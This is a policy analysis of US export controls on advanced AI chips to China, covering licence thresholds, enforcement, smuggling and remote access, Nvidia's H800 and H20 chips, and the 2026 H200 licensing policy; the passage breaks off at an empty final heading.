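# Export rules or enforcement: which limits foreign access to AI compute more?

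## What the export rules forbid, who enforces them, and what analysts disagree about

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and later rules have added more chips, buyers and countries. The rules are meant to limit the AI compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models) available to Chinese companies and the Chinese military. A lot still reaches them, some through crime and some through sales and rentals that the law allows. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate committee he believed that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that his company had complied with the rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Analysts disagree about whether the content of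 the rules or the effort put into enforcing them does more to determine how much compute gets through.

### Which chips, which buyers

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and AI chips can do a great many of them at once, which ordinary processors cannot. Only a few companies can make these chips, because they contain billions of transistors, need some of the world's most sophisticated factories and depend on scarce, specialized memory, according to ABC News's *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Most of the leading designs are American. In *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, published before the 2024 election by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen of CSIS put the American-designed share of AI chips in Chinese data centres at more than 90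 percent. Factories in Taiwan make many of these chips, but US export controls still apply because the "foreign direct product" rule covers goods that foreign plants make with American technology.

US officials identify advanced chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The main threshold has been 4,800 since November 2023, less than a third of the H100's TPP.

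The H100 also serves as a unit for adding up different kinds of chips. Any batch of chips with a combined TPP of 158,000 counts as ten H100-equivalents (H100e). The unit measures only arithmetic speed, but a chip running a finished AI model spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so newer rules add a second threshold for memory speed. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats both speeds as proxies for how useful a chip is in training advanced AI.

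The rules depend on the destination and the buyer as well as the threshold. They are strictest for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A rule based only on the buyer's address would be easy to evade, because a Chinese company could buy through a subsidiary in Singapore. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, extended the licence requirement to any company that is headquartered in one of the listed places or whose ultimate parent is (BIS, 2023). The change took effect that November. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence.

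The Entity List long omitted a listed company's subsidiaries unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named them too. BIS moved to close this gap in September 2025 with a rule covering any firm at least half owned by listed parties, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, said in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that the administration then shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation.

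The policy for judging licence applications can matter as much as the threshold. Officials may start from a presumption of approval, decide case by case, or start from a presumption of denial, which in practice comes close to a ban. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed only this policy. For exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau, it moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence for the same chips as before, but they now had a reasonable chance of getting one. The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese-headquartered companies buying outside China, so a firm in Shenzhen now had a better chance of getting these chips than its own subsidiary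 in Malaysia.

### What enforcement consists of

Sellers do most of the daily work. They have to find out who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for, and to stop when something looks wrong. The October 2023 rule gave them five new "red flags" to look for. Whether a rule applies often depends on what the seller knows. Under the November 2026 rule on data centres, the licence requirement applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use at the time of the transaction, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). In export law, "knowledge" covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Sellers can still miss a front company through carelessness or deliberately avoid asking questions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony,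 Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire took the December hearings as a lesson in the risks of "outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies".

Government enforcement begins with end-use checks, in which officials visit the declared buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as declared. BIS agents also investigate suspected diversion, in which a chip goes to a buyer, place or use other than the declared one. BIS can impose civil penalties itself, while criminal cases go to the Justice Department. The agency's work covers far more than chips. Allen counted fewer than 600 BIS employees responsible for all American technology with both civilian and military uses.

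The fines can be large. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping $126 million of equipment through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The statute allows a fine of at most twice the value of the goods, which is what the company paid. In June the German firm Bosch, which had reported itself, agreed to pay $36 million, half the value of its unlicensed shipments to the Chinese company Huawei. Neither case involved AI chips, and both punished established companies with assets to seize and reputations to protect. Applied Materials made its shipments in 2021 and 2022, about four years before the penalty, and a shell company set up for a few shipments has little reason to fear a fine that comes so late.

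### Four ways to get compute

A restricted country can buy chips legally, smuggle them, rent them over a network or make its own. Changing the rules and increasing enforcement have quite different effects on each of these options.

| Channel | What a change of rule can do | What enforcement can do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase | Close it, by lowering thresholds, refusing licences or filling gaps | Little, except where a buyer breaks the terms of a licence |
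| Smuggling | Nothing directly, since the trade is already illegal; it can make detection easier | Stop it, or make it slow and expensive |
| Remote access | Make large rentals subject to a licence | Nothing while renting is lawful; afterwards, catch hidden customers |
| Domestic production | Restrict the machines, parts and foreign factories it relies on | Stop diversion of those machines and unmask front companies |

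The rules also allow some sales that officials did not mean to permit. McGuire gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The rules do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States, so suppliers can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence, and adding enforcement agents would not stop them.

Smuggling is the physical movement of controlled chips into a restricted country in breach of US rules. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist describe two main routes in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In one, shell companies buy modest lots from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud business as a front, order large volumes directly from server builders and re-export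 part of them. Some tricks are very simple, such as labelling a shipment as tea or toys.

Remote access, the use of chips over a network, was for years the clearest gap in the law. The Chinese AI company iFlytek used Nvidia's A100 chips by renting them through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. US export law governs the movement of goods and technology, and Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that providing cloud computing power has not counted as an export for nearly twenty years. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to give the Commerce Department authority over remote use, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Ten months later, with the bill still not law, the Bureau of Industry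 and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applied a licence requirement to the chips instead. A seller needs a licence to supply a data centre that it knows will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or the other listed places. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, and renting below it remains lawful.

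The United States has the least direct control over China's domestic chip production. It cannot forbid Huawei to design chips or Chinese factories to make them, but it can withhold the equipment they need. Feith thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important export-control issue, and complains that China still buys enormous volumes of it from American firms shipping from offshore sites and from Japanese and Dutch suppliers. Stopping those purchases would require action by allied governments as well as a better American rule.

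The two columns of the table overlap. Grunewald and Fist want BIS to require notification whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad, and to make proof of a chip's location a condition of export licences. Both proposals would change the rules to improve enforcement. The November 2026 rule likewise requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. A workable test is whether a measure makes a lawful transaction unlawful or makes an unlawful one more likely to fail, and the new licence requirements do some of both.

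### Who thinks what

The case that enforcement is the weak link rests on the incentives to smuggle. Grunewald and Fist point out that Nvidia's chips outperform the ones Chinese laboratories can lawfully buy, that China has a long record of smuggling American technology with few penalties, and that chip companies lack the defence industry's experience in exporting sensitive goods. They add that the agency's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew. Allen made a similar argument a year earlier. He admired the design of the 2022 controls but saw a "critical gap" between that design and the resources for carrying it out. The CNAS paper's own median estimate counts against this view, since it attributes to smuggled chips about a tenth of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1 to 40 percent. The other sources it considered were legally exported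 Nvidia H20s and Huawei's own chips.

McGuire and Feith put more weight on what the rules allow. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* calls the January 2026 policy "strategically incoherent and unenforceable" in its title and describes it as a loosening of restrictions. Feith lists more failings: uncertain policy on which chips China may have, too few additions to the Entity List, loose controls on equipment, no answer (as of June 2026) to remote access, and an apparent gap that let the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms buy Nvidia's top Blackwell chips for months. The early history supports their view, because stricter enforcement would not have fixed the flaws in the 2022 rule. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, that rule relied too heavily on the speed of the links between chips, which manufacturers could easily adjust, and took too little account of what a buyer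 could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

Others doubt that either the rules or their enforcement matters very much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a policy built around hardware no longer suits AI, because developers now get large gains from better algorithms and model design. Its main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals despite the controls. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) focuses on domestic supply, contending that Beijing would rather have its companies buy Chinese chips even if those chips are less advanced, so the American ban had been giving China what it wanted.

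The efficiency argument is only partly about access, since a better algorithm changes what a country can do with its compute without changing how much crosses the border. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project also told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that efficiency and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier". The argument from domestic chips is relevant to access, since home-made compute can replace what the rules keep out, but Feith disputes the premise. He notes that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls to spur it on, and that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia.

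Hardly anyone holds only one of these views. Feith asked the Senate for "stronger rules" and "tighter enforcement" in the same sentence. Chatham House accepts that controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies, but lists smuggling among the reasons the policy fails. CNAS (2026), the main source of the enforcement argument, also criticized the content of the January 2026 rule, warning that the exports it permits would erode America's main advantage and calling its safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Criticisms of the rules and of enforcement tend to overlap because a rule that allows exports under certain conditions creates more work for enforcers.

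### Total effect and marginal effect

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing what has reduced China's access most since 2022 with what would reduce it most if Washington strengthened it now. James Sanders of CNAS addressed both in The Cipher Brief. He said that the controls remain effective even at the present level of smuggling, and also that the United States could cut smuggling to negligible levels if it had the political will. These claims are compatible because the first is about the controls' total effect and the second is about the further reduction that stronger enforcement could achieve.

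Let *D* be the foreign compute that Chinese buyers would acquire with no rules, *r* the share of it that the rules forbid, and *l* the leakage, meaning the share of forbidden compute that arrives anyway. Buyers then get *D*(1 − *r*) lawfully and *Drl* unlawfully, so the controls cut their access by *Dr*(1 − *l*). Because *r* and 1 − *l* are multiplied together, nobody can split that reduction into a part due to rules and a part due to enforcement. The reduction is zero if the rules forbid nothing or if all the forbidden compute arrives anyway.

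The marginal question has an answer, but it depends on the starting point. In an invented example, *D* is 100. If the rules forbid 80 and a quarter of that leaks, buyers get 20 lawfully and 20 by smuggling. Perfect enforcement would remove 20, while a ban on all remaining sales, leaking at the same rate, would remove 15. If the rules instead forbid only 50 and a tenth of that leaks, perfect enforcement would remove 5 and a full ban would remove 45. Two analysts who agree on every principle could therefore recommend opposite policies because they looked at different years or estimated leakage differently.

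Leakage probably changes when the rule does, although the algebra treats it as constant. When Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Grunewald and Fist expected smuggled chips to make up a much larger share of the chips China acquired, because a legal alternative was gone. Leakage may also alter the effect of a rule change. China had received no H200s by April 2026, months after Washington agreed to allow them, and Feith suggested that some buyers may already have been getting better chips through smuggling, remote access and overseas purchases.

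## The H800 and H20: chips Nvidia designed to stay within the rules

Twice since 2022, Nvidia has redesigned its AI chips to fall just under a US export threshold, first with the H800 and then with the H20. Chinese companies have legally bought very large numbers of these chips. The US government responded to the H800 by rewriting the threshold, and to the H20 by stopping its sale for about three months in 2025. That pause makes it possible to estimate how much smuggling can make up for a sudden loss of legal supply.

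### Cutting the connection

The October 2022 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence for a chip only if it met two thresholds. It had to reach a processing score of 4,800, calculated in much the same way as today's TPP, and be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Traffic between a chip and its own memory did not count towards the second threshold.

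Both numbers came from Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists its speed as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which works out to a processing score of 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips idle while they wait for data.

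To make the A800, Nvidia kept the A100's processor and cut its links to 400 gigabytes a second. By November 2022, a month after the rule came out, at least two Chinese server makers were offering the A800, one of them in a product it had previously advertised with the A100. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted by Euronews (2022) said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second point mattered legally because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes a second. In August 2022, Nvidia had disclosed that the controls threatened $400 million of its expected quarterly sales in China, according to Fortune (2023).

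Nvidia made the H800 by applying the same idea to the much faster H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), an account of how DeepSeek worked with the chip, gives its link speed as 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. The H800 is as fast as the H100 on the 8-bit and 16-bit numbers that AI models use, so each one counts as one H100e.

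DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). To work around the slower links, it fitted every eight-chip server with eight fast network cards, scheduled calculations to overlap with communication, and during training avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several chips and needs very fast links between them. The 2022 rule therefore made DeepSeek do some extra engineering but didn't reduce how fast its chips could do arithmetic.

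CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of A800s and H800s in China at 790,000, all bought before the next rule restricted them, and names Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance as buyers. It doesn't break the total down by model. An A800 is worth about 0.32 H100 equivalents (H100e) and an H800 about 1, so the total is between about 250,000 H100e if nearly all were A800s and 790,000 if nearly all were H800s.

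### Rewriting the threshold

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned of uncontrolled chips that were nearly as good as the controlled ones for training AI models. It dropped the connection test, so a processing score of 4,800 or more was enough by itself to require a licence, and the A800 and the H800 both became controlled.

To stop buyers from simply combining many smaller chips, BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimetres. A small chip made with advanced technology has a low TPP but a high density. For chips meant for data centres, the two measures worked together like this:

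| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence required |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| Anything lower | Anything lower | Neither |

The H20 is below all of these limits. It performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, about 1 percent below 2,400. The only other limit that matters for a chip below 2,400 is a density of 3.2. Nvidia built the H20 from the same 814-square-millimetre processor as the H100, so its density is about 2.9.

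The H20's density is low because nearly half of its computing blocks are switched off. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reported that only 78 of the processor's 144 blocks were active. The formula divides by the processor's whole area, including the inactive parts, so Nvidia could lower the density by disabling blocks on a large, expensive chip.

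Nvidia also moved quickly. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described the H20 on 9 November 2023, eight days before the new rule's general effective date, and reported that Nvidia already had samples. They had expected the rule to close every loophole they could think of.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
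| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 19 | 19 | 2.9 |
| Link speed (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Over the 2022 thresholds | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Over the 2023 licence thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The H20's links are back at 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's, because the 2023 rule no longer limited link speed. The rule didn't limit memory either, so the H20's is larger and faster than the H100's. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, called it a "neat trick" that Nvidia had pushed the uncontrolled specifications as high as they would go. He said that officials typically draw a line and new chips appear right below it.

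### Why a slow chip sold so well

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, puts it at 3.3 to 6.7 times slower than the H100 in AI work. Arithmetic speed matters less for inference, which means running a finished model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read much of the model from memory again.

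*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) estimates how H20s perform when a large DeepSeek model answers 64 requests at once. Generating text takes about 11 arithmetic operations for every byte the chip reads from memory. In the time it takes to read a byte, the H20 can do about 74 operations and the H100 about 590, so memory speed limits both chips. When an H20's memory is 80 percent busy, its processor is only 12 percent busy. Liu calculated these figures from the model and the chips' specifications rather than measuring them, but they fit the performance that others report. The H20's memory is 19 percent faster than the H100's. Patel and colleagues found the H20 over 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports 20 percent more tokens per second at its peak, and a 25 percent shorter wait between tokens when it serves few users at a time.

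The H20 also became more useful after BIS wrote the rule, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *The H20 Problem* in the spring of 2025. Developers had begun to use inference during training, to write synthetic training data and to let models practise on problems by reinforcement learning, so a threshold meant to restrict training was allowing a chip that was increasingly good for it. Newer "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also use large amounts of inference on a single answer.

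China imported H20s in very large volumes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the imports at almost $18 billion between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the stop in April 2025, or around 220,000 H100e. That is roughly 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each. IFP gives similar figures, with about 1 million H20s already in China and another 1.3 million ordered by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for $16 billion, also about $12,000 each. CSIS expected 1.9 million H20s and related B20s over 2024 and 2025, based on forecasts from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

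Epoch AI's H100e conversion counts only arithmetic, so it equates the 1.5 million imported H20s with only 220,000 H100s. In memory bandwidth, they equal about 1.75 million H100s, eight times as many. The bandwidth figure better reflects how useful the chips are to a company that mainly wants to serve a chatbot to millions of users.

### The stop of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplies it could no longer use. The company said on its earnings call that the chip had no market outside China and that the government had allowed no grace period to sell off its stock (AllMind, *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*).

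In 2023 BIS told companies that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The H20 figures suggest that buyers stockpiled anyway. Nvidia's H20 sales and blocked shipments for the quarter totaled $7.1 billion, about twice the $3.6 billion quarterly average if $18 billion is spread over the chip's life of roughly five quarters.

The stop on H20 sales could be seen as either a rule change or an act of enforcement. BIS did not move the thresholds. Since 2022 the rules have also forbidden supplying chips, even weaker ones, for a "supercomputer" in China, and IFP had argued just before the stop that the H20 orders probably broke this limit. It calculated that a Chinese company could put only about 2,700 H20s in one data centre without breaking the limit, so 1.3 million chips would have to be spread across around 500 data centres, which nobody would build.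 IFP later added that the government's notice to Nvidia had cited the supercomputer restriction. On that reading, BIS was enforcing an old rule. In practice, though, Nvidia had been selling the chip openly for more than a year with what it described as the previous administration's approval, and a one-page notice made the trade illegal overnight, without any extra inspectors.

Washington reversed course in July, and by August it was allowing H20 sales in return for a 15 percent fee (Miller, Heim and Schneider, *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*, 2025), though it kept the licence requirement. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), Beijing then barred H20 imports, ostensibly to promote Chinese chips. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire thinks the ban was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better American chips, and in December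 2025 Washington agreed to allow sales of the far more powerful H200.

### How much smuggling replaced

The three months between the stop and its reversal are a natural experiment because a legal supply suddenly disappeared while already-banned chips stayed banned. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally in that period, almost $400 million of it through a single seller called Gate of the Era. Epoch AI converts the total into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents, assuming that 55 percent were B200s, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation that Washington had never allowed into China. When the government lifted the stop in July, grey-market demand seemed to ease.

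In dollars, smuggling replaced very little of Nvidia's lost sales. Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in April and expected to lose a further $8 billion in the quarter to late July, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Data Center Revenue Surges to $39.1B Despite China Export Hit*. If that forecast is right, lost sales total $10.5 billion, and the $1 billion of smuggled chips equals about a tenth of that. Even a tenth is generous, because Epoch AI treats the $1 billion as a resale figure and thinks grey-market prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. At the manufacturer's prices, the share would be 5 or 6 percent.

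Measured in compute, the answer looks very different. If China imported 220,000 H100e of H20s over about five quarters, it imported an average of 44,000 H100e per quarter. Smugglers also brought in about 44,000 H100e, so they replaced an average quarter's supply.

Part of the gap comes from comparing with different things. The $10.5 billion reflects the rush of orders in 2025, when demand was almost three times the average, while the compute comparison uses an average quarter. The rest comes from what the buyers were paying for. H20 buyers paid about $82,000 per H100e, because they were really buying memory. Buyers of smuggled chips paid about $23,000 per H100e, grey-market markup included, because a B200 packs in so much arithmetic. Calculating every combination separates the two effects:

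| Smuggled chips as a share of | By value | By arithmetic (H100e) | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales lost, 9 April to late July | 10% | 34% | at most 6% |
| An average quarter of H20 sales | 28% | 100% | at most 16% |

The last column generously assumes that all 24,000 smuggled chips were B200s, with 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth each. Even so, smugglers would have had to bring in about six times as many chips to match the memory bandwidth of an average quarter's H20s. The smuggled chips may therefore have made up for a large part of the missing H20s in training, but they made up for very little in running models. The Financial Times could only count the sales it found, so all of these shares could be too low. But undetected smuggling would have to be several times larger than the known trade to change the conclusion about running models.

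These shares don't measure the effect of the stop, because much of the smuggling would surely have happened without it. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2024, when the H20 was freely available, works out at about 40,000 H100e a quarter. That estimate includes undetected smuggling and the 44,000 does not, so the trade may still have grown. Blackwell chips, which were reaching the market in large numbers around the time of the stop, would have attracted smugglers anyway, since no legal chip came close to them for training. Some of the servers that arrived in April or May must have been ordered before anyone knew the H20 would be unavailable. Epoch AI also cannot tell how many of these chips are part of the criminal case over diverted Super Micro servers.

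The best evidence that the halt in H20 sales caused some of the smuggling is that grey-market demand eased when the halt ended. This evidence is weak, because Beijing's restrictions came soon afterwards and the H20s never returned in quantity. If buyers had been smuggling because they couldn't get H20s, they should have gone back to the grey market that autumn, but Epoch AI does not know whether they did.

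### What each side makes of the case

The A800, H800 and H20 are a strong example for the view that the content of the rules matters most. Nvidia sold hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s, and then about 1.5 million H20s, openly and with its lawyers' approval. More BIS agents would not have stopped those sales. A change in the text of the rules ended the H800 trade, and a letter ended the H20 trade. When one commenter suggested in 2023 that companies' own compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, BIS replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". The H20 complied with those rules by only 32 points, against a threshold of 2,400. IFP proposed improving the rules by adding memory bandwidth to the thresholds and having a technical team in government look out for chips like the H20 in advance. It estimates that the H800 was on sale for nearly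 seven months before the government blocked it, and the H20 for over a year.

The chip thresholds are very easy to enforce. The 2022 text defines a chip's speed as the highest figure in the manufacturer's own manual or brochure, so an official can check it from a desk, and the manufacturer is a large American company with strong reasons to comply. The supercomputer limit is much harder to enforce because somebody has to know how many chips a Chinese company has put in one building. IFP thinks Tencent and DeepSeek both probably broke it, and nobody stopped them. If BIS had enforced that limit from the start, the gap in the thresholds would have mattered much less. After the H20 became illegal, more than $1 billion of other banned chips still entered China within about three months, and redrafting the thresholds could not fix that failure.

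The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) thinks the halt to H20 sales was a mistake. Its paper *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that the government punished Nvidia for obeying the rules by changing them afterwards, and gave Chinese buyers a reason to switch to Huawei permanently. The paper also describes the H20 as comparable to the H100, but the H20 is far slower at arithmetic, even though its memory is comparable. IFP replied that Huawei could not make nearly enough chips to fill the gap. Beijing's behaviour after July is also a problem for ITIF's argument, because selling H20s could keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips only as long as Beijing let them buy.

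## The 2026 decision to license H200 sales to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The BIS rule allowing these sales took effect on 15 January 2026. The H200 has the H100's processor with larger and faster memory, so it counts as one H100e and does arithmetic almost seven times as fast as the H20. By late November 2026 US officials had approved exports of nearly 880,000 chips under the new policy, but probably fewer than a tenth had reached mainland China.

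### What an exporter has to promise

A chip moves from presumed denial to case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X is only just within them, at about 20,900 and 6,000, which suggests that officials set the limits to include it. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both.

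The Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Nvidia therefore can't design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H800 and H20.

For each product, the total TPP sent to China and Macau is also capped at half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count starts when the product first went on sale, so Nvidia can include every H200 it has sold in the United States. McGuire cites estimates of about 2 million, which would allow sales of 1 million to China, and perhaps another million of the older H100. CNAS puts the cap at almost 900,000 H200-equivalents.

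The other conditions are mostly promises, and they differ a lot in how easily anyone could check them:

| Condition | Evidence the exporter provides | What a real check would take |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is under both performance limits | Tests by an independent American laboratory on a sample of each batch | Reading the laboratory's certificate |
| China gets no more than half of US volume | Sales figures | Auditing the exporter's accounts |
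| US customers face no delays and lose no factory capacity | A certificate with supporting data | Working out what the factories would otherwise have made |
| No military, intelligence or weapons use, including by remote access | A certificate and the customer's description of how it screens users | Inspecting user records in China |
| Cloud customers don't pass trained models to undisclosed users | A certificate, based on the customer's word | Tracing files that are easy to copy |
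| The site is physically secure | A description of the customer's security | Visiting the site |

The laboratory must test the chips in the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Shenzhen crosses the Pacific twice. Nvidia can't avoid the detour, because the new policy covers only exports from the United States and a direct shipment from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial.

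The detour also lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States. The tariff is separate from the BIS rule, and IAPS points out that it applies only to the H200 and the MI325X. Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* had asked how the government could legally charge a fee on these sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and an import tariff is one way around that.

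### Why McGuire calls the policy incoherent

McGuire objects that the rule treats the chips as a serious security risk and then creates a way to sell them. He thinks the conditions would block most or all exports if officials applied them faithfully. One such condition is the promise about American supply. High-bandwidth memory, which every advanced AI chip needs, is scarce worldwide, so a chip built for China very likely uses memory that could have gone into a chip for an American buyer. The rule would do nothing about the risks that justified controls if officials applied the conditions loosely.

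The end-use promises are hard to verify. If Alibaba gave Nvidia a false answer about who would use its cloud, Nvidia might pass it to BIS without knowing it was false. Alibaba's records are in China, where US officials have no power to demand them. An inspector who got into the data centre would see the chips but not who had logged in to them, and a military laboratory could rent time through another company. To punish the exporter, the Commerce Department would have to show that the exporter knew its certificate was false, which McGuire considers difficult or impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also calls the H200 requirements "difficult to audit and enforce".

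BIS promised to confirm the certificates routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It also estimated that the rule would lead to 100 more licence applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork for exporters, or about 17 minutes per application. Agencies produce these estimates as a formality, but 17 minutes is very little time for nine certifications.

McGuire estimates that a million H200s would raise the AI compute China installs in 2026 by 250 percent, compared with relying on domestic chips alone. This implies that domestic output is worth about 400,000 H200s. CNAS seems to use a similar baseline, since it describes its figure of 900,000 as over twice what Chinese factories should produce in the year. The percentage is so large partly because the baseline is small and leaves out smuggling. If smugglers kept bringing in about 40,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, Epoch AI's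 median estimate for 2024, the baseline would be 560,000 and the increase would still be about 180 percent. Both estimates assume that Nvidia sells up to the cap and that Beijing admits every chip.

He also worries about the precedent. He calculates that if Washington applied the same formula to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2027, China could buy 2.5 million GB300s and increase the compute it adds that year by over 1,000 percent.

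### The case for selling

BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* reports that the Trump administration argued that restrictions had ceded ground to Chinese competitors and that American chips should stay at the centre of the world's AI infrastructure. Market figures partly support this argument. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share of China's AI server chip market fell from roughly 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41 percent. But Beijing was promoting domestic chips throughout those years, so American controls can't explain all of the fall.

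Nvidia praised the January rule as "a thoughtful balance that is great for America", as quoted in *U.S. chip policy on China* (Moretti, 2026), written for a Chinese state magazine. Jensen Huang told a podcaster in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). ITIF adds that selling the H200 would not give away the American lead, because the chip belongs to a generation that Nvidia first released in 2022 and has since replaced. The tariff would also bring in money for taxpayers.

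Most of these benefits depend on Chinese companies buying the chips in large numbers, but ITIF itself had said that Beijing preferred that they buy domestic ones.

### What Washington approved

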